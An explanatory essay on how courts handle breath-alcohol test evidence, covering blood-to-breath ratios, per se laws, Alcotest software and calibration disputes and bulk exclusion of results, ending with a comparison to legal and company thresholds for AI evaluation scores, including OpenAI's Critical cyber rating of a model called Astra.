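In December 2007 a highway patrol sergeant saw Terry Vangelder driving a pickup truck at more than 125 miles per hour near San Diego. Vangelder showed few signs of impairment in roadside sobriety tests. Two breath samples at the county jail each read 0.08 per cent, California's limit, and a blood sample taken about 15 minutes later gave about 0.088. The jury convicted him of driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more but couldn't agree on whether he had driven under the influence. His appeal led to the California Supreme Court's decision in *People v. Vangelder* (2013), which concerned testimony that the physiologist Michael Hlastala wanted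 to give the jury. He wanted to say that breath machines are inaccurate even when they work perfectly.

### From breath to blood to driving

Alcohol impairs driving by acting on the brain. The police cannot sample the brain, or easily draw blood from the arteries that feed it, so they measure alcohol elsewhere in the body and infer impairment from that measurement in several steps.

The machine is supposed to capture air from deep in the lungs, where blood and air exchange gases. A recent drink or a burp can leave alcohol in the mouth and raise the reading, so California officers must watch a driver for 15 minutes before the test. Hlastala objected that air also picks up alcohol from the wet lining of the airways, so the sample never measures only the alcohol from deep in the lungs.

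Estimating blood alcohol from lung air relies on Henry's law. In a closed container at a fixed temperature, the alcohol vapour above a liquid is proportional to the alcohol in the liquid. Lungs are not closed containers, and the ratio of alcohol in breath to alcohol in blood varies with body temperature, breathing pattern and the share of red cells in the blood.

Blood from a vein is an imperfect standard too. While the body is still absorbing a drink, venous blood can contain less alcohol than the arterial blood reaching the brain, and breath tracks arterial blood more closely. If the two tests disagree at that stage, the breath reading may be the better guide to impairment.

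The police also test people after they have stopped driving, when their alcohol level may have risen or fallen. California lets jurors presume that a driver who tests at 0.08 within three hours was at 0.08 while driving. Finally, people with the same amount of alcohol in the brain don't all drive equally badly.

### Why machines assume a ratio of 2,100 to 1

To convert breath to blood, US machines assume that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. If a driver's true ratio is *R*, then:

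Blood alcohol = reading × *R* / 2,100

For someone whose ratio is 1,700, a reading of 0.080 means a blood level of 0.080 × 1,700 / 2,100, or about 0.065 per cent.

| Driver's ratio | Blood alcohol at a reading of 0.080 |
|---|---:|
| 1,100 (an extreme case) | 0.042% |
| 1,700 (about the lowest in one experiment) | 0.065% |
| 2,100 (the machine's assumption) | 0.080% |
| 2,300 (about average) | 0.088% |
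| 3,063 (the highest in the same experiment) | 0.117% |

Researchers chose the blood-to-breath ratio after taking blood and breath samples from the same people at the same time. As in a black-box study, they didn't need to know why the two measurements differed. The average ratio was about 2,300 in most of the studies. Robert Borkenstein, who invented the Breathalyzer, testified that researchers had settled on 2,100 because they wanted almost no readings that overstated blood alcohol.

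He was one of ten experts at a hearing that New Jersey's highest court ordered for *State v. Downie* (1990). Another, Kurt Dubowski, had compared 388 pairs of blood and breath samples. The breath reading was too low in 86 per cent of them and materially too high in 2.3 per cent. The court concluded from this that the machine had a "maximum overestimation error margin of 2.3%".

That confuses how often the machine overestimates with how much. At the lowest blood-to-breath ratio Dubowski measured in another experiment, 1,706, a reading would be 23 per cent above the true blood level. Nor is 2.3 per cent the false positive rate, because most overestimates don't affect guilt. If the limit is 0.08, a driver with a ratio of 1,700 is wrongly put over it only if her blood level is between about 0.065 and 0.08, since at a lower level she would still pass and at a higher one she is guilty anyway. The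 errors fall on people just under the limit, and among them the rate could be well above 2.3 per cent. Dubowski's subjects had also finished absorbing their alcohol, but drivers may not have.

### How New Jersey's judges and California's legislators removed the ratio

New Jersey's statute prohibited driving with 0.10 per cent or more of alcohol "in the defendant's blood" and set no limit for breath. The court held, by five votes to one, that a breath reading of 0.10 was enough to convict. Garibaldi reasoned that the legislature cared about alcohol in the arterial blood that reaches the brain, and that breath was the best practical measure of it.

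Justice Stein, dissenting, accused the majority of rewriting the statute, which was the legislature's job. He also thought a "relatively minor adjustment" to the machines' ratio could eliminate material overestimates. The adjustment might not have been so minor, because if machines had assumed a ratio of 1,706 to protect the driver with the lowest ratio in Dubowski's experiment, a driver with an average ratio would not have read 0.10 until her blood alcohol reached about 0.135. Nebraska's courts went further in 1987 and cut a reading to 52.38 per cent of its value, to allow for a ratio as low as 1,100, so a driver needed a reading of about 0.19 to reach a limit of 0.10. The state's highest court abandoned that rule in 2000.

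Stein's complaint about who should change the law is harder to answer, but in California the legislature did change it. The state had created its per se offence in 1981 and defined it by blood alone. Defendants who had taken breath tests began to argue about the ratio. In December 1988 an appeals court overturned Bruce McDonald's conviction because the trial judge had kept the jury from considering how much ratios vary. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Drunk Driving Reversal Casts Shadow Over Breath Tests* (1988) that the decision could help other defendants challenge their tests.

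In 1976, Dubowski and a colleague had proposed ending the conversion of breath readings to blood levels and writing a breath limit into the statute instead. California's legislators took up the idea within months of McDonald's appeal. A 1990 amendment defined the percentage of alcohol in a driver's blood as grams per 100 millilitres of blood "or grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath". The old ratio remains, since 210 litres is 2,100 times 100 millilitres, but it now sets the breath limit. The prosecution therefore no longer has to assume anything about a particular driver's body.

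Donald Bransford, whose breath read 0.09, tried to argue about his own blood-to-breath ratio. The jury acquitted him of driving under the influence but convicted him of the per se offence. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), Justice Mosk held that the amended law covered driving with either the prohibited blood level or the prohibited breath level. He quoted Washington's highest court on a similar law: "The statute does not presume, it defines." The ratio was therefore irrelevant.

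Justice Kennard objected that the statute's first sentence still prohibited only alcohol in the blood, and that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Mosk had conceded that her reading was possible. Mosk was probably right about what legislators wanted, since their committee reports mentioned eliminating the conversion. But they could have avoided the dispute by explicitly making it a crime to drive with a given breath level.

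### Where a driver can still argue about the ratio

To prove the separate charge of driving under the influence, a California prosecutor must show that alcohol impaired the driver. Jurors may infer impairment from a blood alcohol level of 0.08, but the driver may rebut the inference. A breath test result must be converted to a blood alcohol level, so the breath-to-blood ratio matters again.

The California Supreme Court's *People v. McNeal* (2009) allows a driver facing this charge to offer evidence about his own ratio or about how ratios vary in the population. Timmie McNeal had driven through two red lights and produced two readings of 0.10. The new rule didn't help him, because he had also slurred his speech and failed every sobriety test he tried. His jury had convicted him of driving under the influence but could not agree on the per se charge, the reverse of what happened to Bransford.

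In Vangelder's case, Hlastala tried to avoid *Bransford* by saying that he was criticising the breath sample, not the ratio. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected this on the per se charge. The studies behind the ratio had used ordinary exhaled breath, so anything the airways normally add was already part of the comparison. This reasoning deals well with a bias that affects everyone, but not with differences between drivers, which the legislature had made irrelevant.

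An Arizona appeals court had taken the opposite view in 2012. It allowed evidence about breathing patterns, temperature and red blood cells on both charges, because the evidence was relevant to whether the machine could measure breath accurately. Vangelder's case was a poor test of the issue, because his blood alcohol level was also above the limit and Hlastala had no opinion on whether the breath reading was too high or too low. The US Supreme Court rejected Vangelder's final challenge, according to San Diego's city attorney, Goldsmith, whose office had prosecuted him.

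### Approving machines before anyone goes to trial

The court's other reason was that public officials had already decided the machines were reliable. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes model specifications for breath machines and a list of products that conform to them. The 1993 specifications set eight tests, including tests for accuracy, interference from acetone, vibration and electrical safety. By June 2012 the list had 140 devices.

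California once approved breath-testing machines itself and tested them on people who had been drinking. It approved no new models after 1979, and by the mid-1980s police forces were running out of working machines. In 1985 the state's health department adopted the federal list as an emergency measure, and in 2004 the legislature required laboratories to use listed machines.

NHTSA tested machines with a mechanical simulator that reproduces the pressure, temperature and flow of a human breath. California's advisers considered this scientifically equivalent to the state's tests on people. A simulator may well be better for checking whether a machine correctly measures the air it receives, because every sample is the same. But it has no blood or airways, so it can't show how the alcohol in a person's breath relates to the alcohol in her blood, or whether exhaled air represents the air deep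 in the lungs. The California Supreme Court gave federal approval too much weight when it treated the list of approved machines as an answer to Hlastala. The studies of paired blood and breath samples were a better answer.

Ohio's legislature left the approval of breath-testing machines to the state's director of health. In *State v. Vega* (1984), Pete Vega had a reading of 0.17. His expert wanted to criticise Intoxilyzers in general but knew nothing about the one that had tested Vega. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of this testimony because a defendant may not attack the general reliability of an approved machine. Vega was charged with driving under the influence, so Ohio's rule was not limited to per se offences.

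Later decisions left more room for challenges to a particular test result. In 1988 the Ohio Supreme Court noted with approval that a trial judge had let an expert explain how burping can contaminate a breath sample. In 2005 it said a defendant could argue that his machine had malfunctioned. In *Cincinnati v. Ilg* (O'Donnell, 2014), the court applied the same principle to evidence that the state holds. Daniel Ilg had crashed his car, and his breath test read 0.143. He asked for the machine's data from other tests, which the health department said would cost about $100,000 to copy. The department didn't hand over the data, so the trial judge excluded the reading, and the Ohio Supreme Court upheld that decision.

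The distinction between a general attack and a specific one is hard to maintain. A year before *Ilg*, an Ohio appeals court had asked for guidance to end the uncertainty "percolating in the lower courts", Court News Ohio reported. A design fault or programming error in a model affects every machine of that model, including the one that tested the defendant. A strict reading of *Vega* would therefore let defendants challenge isolated faults but not the most widespread ones.

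### What a legislature can settle by definition

Per se laws have made trials shorter and the rule easier to apply. They also make some drivers guilty who have less than 0.08 per cent alcohol in their blood. The California Supreme Court pointed out that a driver worried about this could choose a blood test. But hardly anyone knows their own ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol.

Whether those convictions are mistakes depends on what the limit is for. If it exists to prevent crashes, venous blood has no special status, and researchers can compare breath readings with crashes directly. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015), a study for NHTSA, compared more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed in Virginia Beach with about 6,000 who had not. After adjustment for age and sex, drivers with a breath level of 0.08 had about four times the crash risk of sober drivers, and those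 at 0.05 had about twice the risk. An earlier study in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale, *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (Blomberg and colleagues, 2005), estimated the risk at 0.08 to be about 2.7 times that of sober drivers. Evidence of this kind can justify a breath limit without any conversion to blood, and it is a better defence of the limit than the claim that the conversion ratio is right for most people.

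These averages don't show that a particular driver at 0.08 was dangerous. They also don't identify 0.08 as a natural cut-off, because risk climbs steadily through that range, and Utah has used 0.05 since 2018. Philadelphia's transit police had the same problem with the cut-off for their 12-minute run, and the Third Circuit made them justify it. Courts give legislatures far more deference. The California Supreme Court cited a standard under which legislatures' factual judgements stand if they are "at least debatable". Elected legislators are the right people to decide how much risk to tolerate, but under that standard they can set a criminal limit without commissioning any study of it.

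Defining the offence by breath also doesn't remove the machine's errors. California's regulations allow a machine to be off by 0.01 in either direction, so one that met the standard could have read 0.08 when Vangelder's breath was at 0.07. In a 2011 case about a suspended licence, an expert put the margin at 0.02. The appeals court refused to allow for it, because no reading below 0.10 would then have counted. In *Hall v. Florida*, the case about IQ scores, the US Supreme Court did require the state to allow for the test's margin of error.

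## Breath-test software, calibration and records in court

Even under a per se law, a driver can argue that the machine was faulty or that someone used it incorrectly. If the fault lies in the software, or with a technician who maintained many machines, the same argument may help thousands of drivers. Courts then have to decide what to do with readings that are probably mostly right when nobody can tell which are wrong.

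### How New Jersey examined the Alcotest

When New Jersey's police could no longer get parts for their old Breathalyzers, the state chose Draeger's Alcotest 7110 to replace them. Twenty drivers in Middlesex County challenged the new device. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the Court took over the cases and appointed a retired appeals judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence and report his findings.

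The Alcotest measures the alcohol in each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, in which alcohol sets off an electrical reaction. A driver blows two times, which gives four readings. If they agree closely enough, the machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. Otherwise, the driver blows again.

Draeger refused to disclose the source code (the instructions its programmers had written) and declined to join the case. After four months of testimony, King found the machine reliable as long as the state made certain changes. Draeger then joined the case, and the Court sent it back so that the drivers could have the code examined. The two sides couldn't agree on an independent firm, so each hired its own, and the firms reached different conclusions. King heard ten more days of testimony and again found the machine reliable, with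 further conditions. The Court largely agreed with him in March 2008.

### What the code review found and what it missed

Draeger's own expert identified the most serious error. The program had room for four readings, but a third breath brings the total to six. Storing the extra readings corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that was the lowest valid reading, the machine overlooked it and reported the next lowest. Suppose a driver produced these results:

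| | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---:|---:|
| First breath | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Second breath | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third breath | 0.082 | 0.081 |

The first breath's readings don't match those of the other two, so only the second and third breaths count. The lowest of their readings is 0.079, which the machine should report as 0.07, under the limit. With the error, it would report 0.08, and the driver would be guilty.

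The printed report still showed all six readings correctly, so the Court did not exclude these tests. It ordered the state to recalculate each result with a formula from Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer who admitted putting the error in the code.

Both firms missed another feature, which Shaffer revealed near the end of his testimony. As a fuel cell ages it reacts more slowly, and the machine stops measuring before the reaction is complete, so the reading comes out low. To compensate, the program could raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. If the infrared reading was 0.100 and the fuel-cell reading was 0.092, the machine might print the fuel-cell reading as 0.094.

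The drivers argued that the machine did not make the two independent measurements Draeger had advertised. The Court agreed that this undercut the marketing but still trusted the results, mainly because the machine had accurately measured solutions of known strength. Those tests were better evidence of accuracy than a code review that had overlooked the adjustment. But the drivers' objection had merit, because if the software moves one reading towards the other, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that both are right. The Court made the state recalibrate its machines every six months instead of every year, partly to catch ageing fuel cells.

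### How closely the readings had to agree

The software accepted sets of four readings that were up to twice as far apart as the Court thought proper. Under the Court's rule, each reading must be within 0.005 or 5 per cent of the average, whichever is greater. In the opinion's example, a driver has readings of 0.089 and 0.080 on the first breath and 0.091 and 0.084 on the second. The average is 0.086, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091. The reading of 0.080 falls just outside it, so the state can't use the result to prove a per se offence, even though all four readings are at or above the legal limit.

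This error mattered because the machine should have required a third breath. The Court pointed out that another breath might have confirmed the result, cast doubt on the machine or cleared the driver. Nobody could take that breath months later. The storage error was easier to correct because the state already had every number it needed.

The Court also set conditions for using the machine in future:

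- Only Draeger may change the software, and each printed report must identify the version.
- The state must give the public specific notice of any change.
- Draeger must offer training to defence lawyers and their experts at a reasonable cost.
- Prosecutors must give the defence 12 documents about the machine, its calibration and the equipment used to calibrate it.
- Prosecutors must put the most important of these in evidence, including the latest calibration report and the certificate for the alcohol solution used to check the machine during the driver's test.
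- The officer who ran the test must be available for questioning.

Several of these conditions concern what PCAST later called validity as applied, because they show whether one machine was working on one night.

New Jersey never used the corrected software on the Alcotest 7110. According to *State v. Chun* (2013), the new version would have made the state's database of test results unusable, and Draeger had said it would stop servicing the machine after 2016. The New Jersey Supreme Court let the state keep the old version as long as it corrected results by hand, using the Court's worksheets. Hand correction was adequate for this error, which was known and left all the readings on paper, but it relied on someone remembering to do the calculation.

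### Who may see the code

Minnesota's police used a different machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, and two defendants, Dale Underdahl and Timothy Brunner, asked for its source code. Underdahl filed no evidence about how the code would help him. Brunner filed nine exhibits, including a computer scientist's testimony about voting machines and the defence experts' report from *Chun*. In *State of Minnesota vs. Dale Lee Underdahl* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court gave Brunner access to the code but refused Underdahl's request.

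A driver can't know what is wrong with a program before anyone has examined it, so it would have been unfair to ask for more than Brunner provided. In practice, the requirement stopped few drivers from getting disclosure. Judges across the state ordered it in more than 4,200 cases. The Minnesota Supreme Court assigned the resulting challenges to a single trial judge and upheld his rulings in *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012). The code was more than 1,100 pages long, and the firm the drivers hired to review it concluded that the machine gave valid readings.

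The drivers had more success challenging a fault that state scientists had been asking the manufacturer about since 2006. If a driver blew very hard, one version of the software required about 1.8 litres of air instead of 1.1, so it could reject an adequate breath as "deficient". An officer could then charge the driver with refusing the test. The judge admitted numerical readings but barred reports of a deficient sample unless other evidence, such as the officer's observations, showed that the software had not caused the result.

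In *Chun*, New Jersey's Supreme Court lowered the minimum breath from 1.5 to 1.2 litres for women over 60, because some of them can't blow more. The state's newer machines still lacked the software update needed for the lower minimum in July 2025, when *Interim Guidance on Refusal Prosecutions with Alcotest 9510 Instruments* (Hilton, 2025) gave police temporary instructions on refusal charges against women of 60 and over.

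The Minnesota judge also barred drivers from repeating the rejected arguments about the code at their own trials. Three of the seven justices dissented. Justice Page argued that jurors might need to hear that the software could miss interference from a mobile phone, to understand why officers should keep phones away from the machine. The majority replied that drivers could still present evidence about phones, and that new evidence about the code could reopen the question. Courts can reasonably settle a question about identical software once, but only if later drivers can reopen it with new evidence.

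The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, faced a similar dispute over DNA software in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors accused Pickett and another man of firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a 10-year-old girl, the Associated Press (2021) reported. Analysts could not use traditional methods on the DNA from two guns and a ski mask, but a program called TrueAllele linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns. Its developer, Mark Perlin, said the source code was a trade secret, and the trial judge denied the defence access to it.

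In the Corey Pickett case, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that an independent expert could examine TrueAllele's code before the hearing on admissibility, according to *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) by the Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief supporting access. The court observed that "software is not immune from error", as quoted in Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

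The counterargument is that people can test a program without reading its code. Forensic's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* presents testing as the proper basis for reliability, though it adds that TrueAllele's maker has let defence experts see the code. Testing is the only way to measure how often a program is wrong, but testers may never try the conditions that trigger a fault. Someone who checked the Alcotest with gas of a known strength would get readings that agreed with each other, so the machine would not require the third sample that caused the storage error. Access to the code matters even more for DNA software, because anyone can check a breath machine with such gas, but nobody knows the right answer for a crime-scene mixture.

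### The skipped thermometer check

Technicians calibrate the Alcotest 7110 with alcohol solutions heated to 34°C, about the temperature of breath. A solution gives off nearly 7 per cent less alcohol vapour for each degree it cools. If it is a degree too cool during calibration, the machine will register the weaker vapour as full strength, and its later readings will all be about 7 per cent too high. A driver at 0.075 would then get a reading of just over 0.080.

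New Jersey's technicians had to check the calibration solution with a thermometer whose accuracy they could trace to the federal standards agency, NIST, and stop if the temperature was off by more than 0.2 degrees. In 2016 prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, who calibrated machines in five counties, with skipping this check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), 20,667 people were tested on his machines. Cassidy was one of them and had pleaded guilty solely because of her reading.

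The state argued that the thermometer was redundant because Draeger's own two probes also measured the temperature. It added that no other state using the Alcotest required a separate thermometer, and that ten things would have to go wrong at once to spoil a result. After hearing five experts, a second special master, Joseph Lisa, found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Draeger made and calibrated both probes and the machine, so they might all share the same error, and nobody knew how uncertain the probes' readings were. Thomas Brettell, the scientist who designed the procedure, thought the results were reliable without the thermometer, but testified that he had included it to guard against this kind of bias.

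The Court ruled all the affected results inadmissible because the state had to prove that the method was reliable without the check and did not do so. Nobody had shown that any particular reading was wrong, and the practice of other states suggests that most were probably right. But a calibration depends on the accuracy of its reference, and the state could not say how far off the reference might have been.

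The Court vacated Cassidy's conviction, though she had died by then, and let other people with closed cases seek relief. It relaxed the usual five-year deadline because the state had taken about a year to notify them. In 2024 the New Jersey Courts were still issuing instructions for drivers who face a new charge and have an earlier conviction that relied on one of Dennis's machines.

### Withheld records in Massachusetts

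Drivers in Massachusetts jointly challenged the state's breath-test machines, a newer model called the Alcotest 9510. A judge found that the machines could measure breath alcohol accurately, but the state's Office of Alcohol Testing had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations from the defence. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), which affected about 27,000 cases, the state's highest court excluded results from June 2011 to April 2019. It also held that people already convicted on those results did not have to prove that the misconduct was egregious.

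The defence needs to see failed calibrations as well as successful ones to find out how often machines failed, or whether a particular machine failed shortly after testing a particular driver. The Uniform Guidelines make employers report unsuccessful validation results for much the same reason. A failed calibration doesn't show that a machine later gave wrong readings, because a technician may have fixed the machine and then calibrated it successfully.

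### Rounding, gas cylinders and repairs

Washington's dispute was over a much smaller departure from the rules. State regulations required the average of a driver's four readings to be rounded to four decimal places, but the Alcotest 9510 dropped the extra digits, so an average of 0.08225 would become 0.0822 instead of 0.0823. The average was used only to check that each reading was within 10 per cent of it, so the mistake moved the permitted range by about 0.0001.

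Trial judges excluded the results in 2022. In *State v. Keller* (2024), the Washington Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to two, holding that the machine didn't have to do the calculation because the state could do it separately, using the four recorded readings. Excluding the results would have encouraged officials to follow their own rules but would not have protected anyone from a false reading. New Jersey wants the extra digits dropped. Ferketic (2024), in *Interim Guidance on DWI Prosecutions with Alcotest 9510 Instruments Pending Firmware Updates*, told police there that the updated software would cut off the average after the fourth decimal place.

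Minnesota also turned to recalculation after errors involving gas cylinders came to light in 2025. Breath machines are checked against gas with a known alcohol concentration. If someone enters 0.080 for a cylinder that actually contains 0.076, a machine that reads 0.080 will pass the check even though it is reading about 5 per cent too high. To find the error afterwards and recalculate the results, the state needs a record of which cylinder was attached and the certificate for its gas.

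An August 2026 order in Jacksonville, Florida, concerned unrecorded repairs to breath-test machines. About 950 cases were pending at the time. An unrecorded repair can hide an earlier fault. If a machine reads high in March, is repaired in April and passes inspection in May, someone who sees only the inspection record has no reason to doubt the March readings.

A driver may have trouble getting repair records even when they exist. *NJ Attorney General Memo to Prosecutors on Documents to always be provided* (Vercammen, 2026) reproduces a state memo that contrasts two New Jersey appeals. In one, the driver got the state's repair logs. In the other, the court said the driver would have to subpoena Draeger for the results of tests the company had run during repairs.

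### Whether to exclude results in bulk

A reading can be correct even if a rule was broken. The storage error in *Chun* and the rounding error in *Keller* left enough data to work out the correct results, so it was reasonable to admit the tests after recalculating them. In *Cassidy*, nobody could recover the temperature of the solution. Nearly every reading may have been correct, but the state could not cite a proper calibration to defend any of them.

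Deciding such cases one at a time would not have solved the problem. If one in every hundred readings from Dennis's machines had been wrong enough to matter, about 207 people would have had a wrong result, but neither they nor the state could have known which results were wrong. Thousands of separate hearings would mostly have repeated the same expert testimony, and drivers who could afford an expert would have done better than those who couldn't.

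Bulk exclusion also benefits people who were certainly over the limit, which is a strong objection to it when readings are high. The solution would have to be more than ten degrees too cool for its temperature alone to turn a true level of 0.079 into a reading of 0.16, and it is hard to believe that both of Draeger's probes would have failed to detect that. If temperature was the only doubt, the Court could have excluded readings near the limit and admitted the rest, as long as it also protected drivers near 0.10, where New Jersey's penalties for a first offence became harsher.

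But if a technician has falsely certified one step, a court has less reason to believe him about the others. The state also chose the procedure, employed the technician and kept the records, so it was much better placed than the drivers to prevent the problem. When officials hide evidence, as they did in Massachusetts, excluding the test results is also meant to discourage them from doing it again. Deterrence would be a weak reason to exclude results over an honest mistake that the state reports promptly and can correct.

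Excluding a reading doesn't always end the prosecution. In May 2023, the New Jersey Supreme Court suspended cases that relied entirely on the Alcotest 9510, but it let prosecutors go ahead without the reading if they had other evidence, such as an officer's observations. A visibly drunk driver could still be convicted. The drivers most likely to benefit were those who showed few signs of impairment, whose cases depended most on the machine's accuracy.

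### When the state buys a new machine

New Jersey's 2023 suspension was meant to last while the courts examined the 9510, which was replacing the older Alcotest. The state had asked for a single proceeding, and the Supreme Court chose Colleen Cunningham's case and appointed a judge to hear the evidence. The two sides spent much of the next two years arguing about who would pay for her experts. Cunningham said she was the named party by chance in a case that would affect drivers across the state. The state replied that she would have needed experts anyway, and that controlling its opponent's budget would give it a conflict of interest. The Court made the state pay for daily transcripts but not for experts.

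Cunningham then withdrew her challenge, and none of the other eight drivers the state had originally identified asked to replace her. On 19 December 2025 the Court dismissed the case and lifted the suspension. According to the order, attached to Blee (2025), *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*, there was no longer a legal question to decide. The Court made no finding that the 9510 is reliable, and individual drivers can still challenge the machine.

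The order also doesn't say what prosecutors must prove, but the state's guidance does. Vercammen (2026), in *Attorney General memo to Prosecutions for DWI Alcotest 9510 machines*, reproduces instructions based on *Chun* and an earlier Breathalyzer case. Prosecutors have to establish that the machine was in working order, that the operator was certified and that the officer followed the official procedure. The February 2026 memo that Vercammen reproduces lists 15 documents they must give the defence in every case that used a 9510. To show that the machine was working, they must put these in evidence:

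- the latest certification report from before the driver's test, covering two adjustments and a check at several alcohol concentrations, with the credentials of the person who did the work
- the installation report for the gas cylinder used to check the machine during the driver's test
- the certificate of analysis for the gas in that cylinder

These requirements concern the individual machine. The guidance relies on the courts' long acceptance of breath testing and on *Chun* to show that the model is accurate. That is weak support, because the *Chun* court expressly made no comment on other Alcotest models or their software.

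The 9510 had also arrived with software that did not follow New Jersey's rules. It reported the average of the four readings, but the state prosecutes drivers on the lowest. For readings of 0.079, 0.081, 0.082 and 0.082, the average of 0.081 is over the limit, but the lowest reading is under it. Ferketic told officers to ignore the displayed result, check with a calculator that the readings agreed, and use the lowest. The mismatch shows why approval of one model's software can't simply carry over to the next, though it doesn't suggest that the 9510 measures alcohol badly.

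A driver challenging the 9510 can now rely on the *Daubert* factors, including the error rate. New Jersey's courts did not use those factors in criminal cases when they decided *Cassidy*. The state plans to ask the Supreme Court to combine any such challenges again, and has told prosecutors to warn drivers that they must pay for their own experts. The public database of 9510 results was still unfinished in February 2026, so defendants had to request data through the prosecutor, at no charge. Few people facing an ordinary drunk-driving charge can afford to litigate on behalf of every other driver in the state, so unless someone else pays, New Jersey's courts may not examine the 9510's accuracy for a long time.

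## AI evaluation scores as legal triggers, and how well they are validated

A driver can be convicted on a breath reading because a legislature set the level at which driving becomes a crime. The EU AI Act and the California and New York laws on advanced AI set no such level for AI evaluation scores. As of December 2026, a developer's legal duties depend mostly on how much computing power it used to train a model. Once those duties apply, developers largely decide for themselves which test results matter.

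### Triggers in EU and US law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and can try to show that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. Its criteria include scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but the Act sets no pass mark. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

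Test results matter more under the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define levels of risk by what a model can do, such as how much it could help with a cyberattack. They then test the model and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under criteria they have set themselves. The code also comes closest to requiring that tests be validated. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test) and external validity (the result holds outside the test), and others must be able to reproduce them. But developers decide what kind of study would show that an evaluation meets these requirements.

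California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework that includes their thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so California enforces triggers that developers write themselves. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Amendments to the act removed an earlier ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

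US federal arrangements are nominally voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell whether any particular score matters.

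The computing power used to train a model is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before testing the model, and the figure stays the same however badly the model performs on tests. But it doesn't directly measure what the model can do. Two models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in their ability to attack a network.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

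OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses descriptions of capabilities instead, at two levels that *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards during development too. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

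The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version gives no details of the evaluations, so readers can learn what OpenAI is worried about but not which score would show that a model had reached the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

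Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also used capability thresholds. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

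Google DeepMind comes closer to using a score. Its Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels", and its researchers set alert thresholds below those levels on early-warning tests. A result above the threshold leads to a closer assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

| Rule | What brings duties into force | Who sets the threshold | Who tests the model |
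|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computing power, or a Commission decision | Legislators and the Commission | Mainly the developer, once covered |
| EU code of practice | Risk levels based on capabilities | The developer | The developer, often with outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power and revenue, then the developer's own thresholds | Legislators, then the developer | The developer |
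| OpenAI's framework | A description of capabilities | OpenAI | OpenAI, with some outside testing |
| Google DeepMind's framework | An alert score, then a description of capabilities | Google DeepMind | Mainly Google DeepMind |

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

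On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain, and in effect required proof that Astra was below the threshold before relaxing these measures.

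Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material during training, a problem known as contamination, so it built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so the drop does not show how much of the first score came from contamination. Even so, a rule that used the original benchmark would have overstated how reliably Astra could attack unfamiliar flaws.

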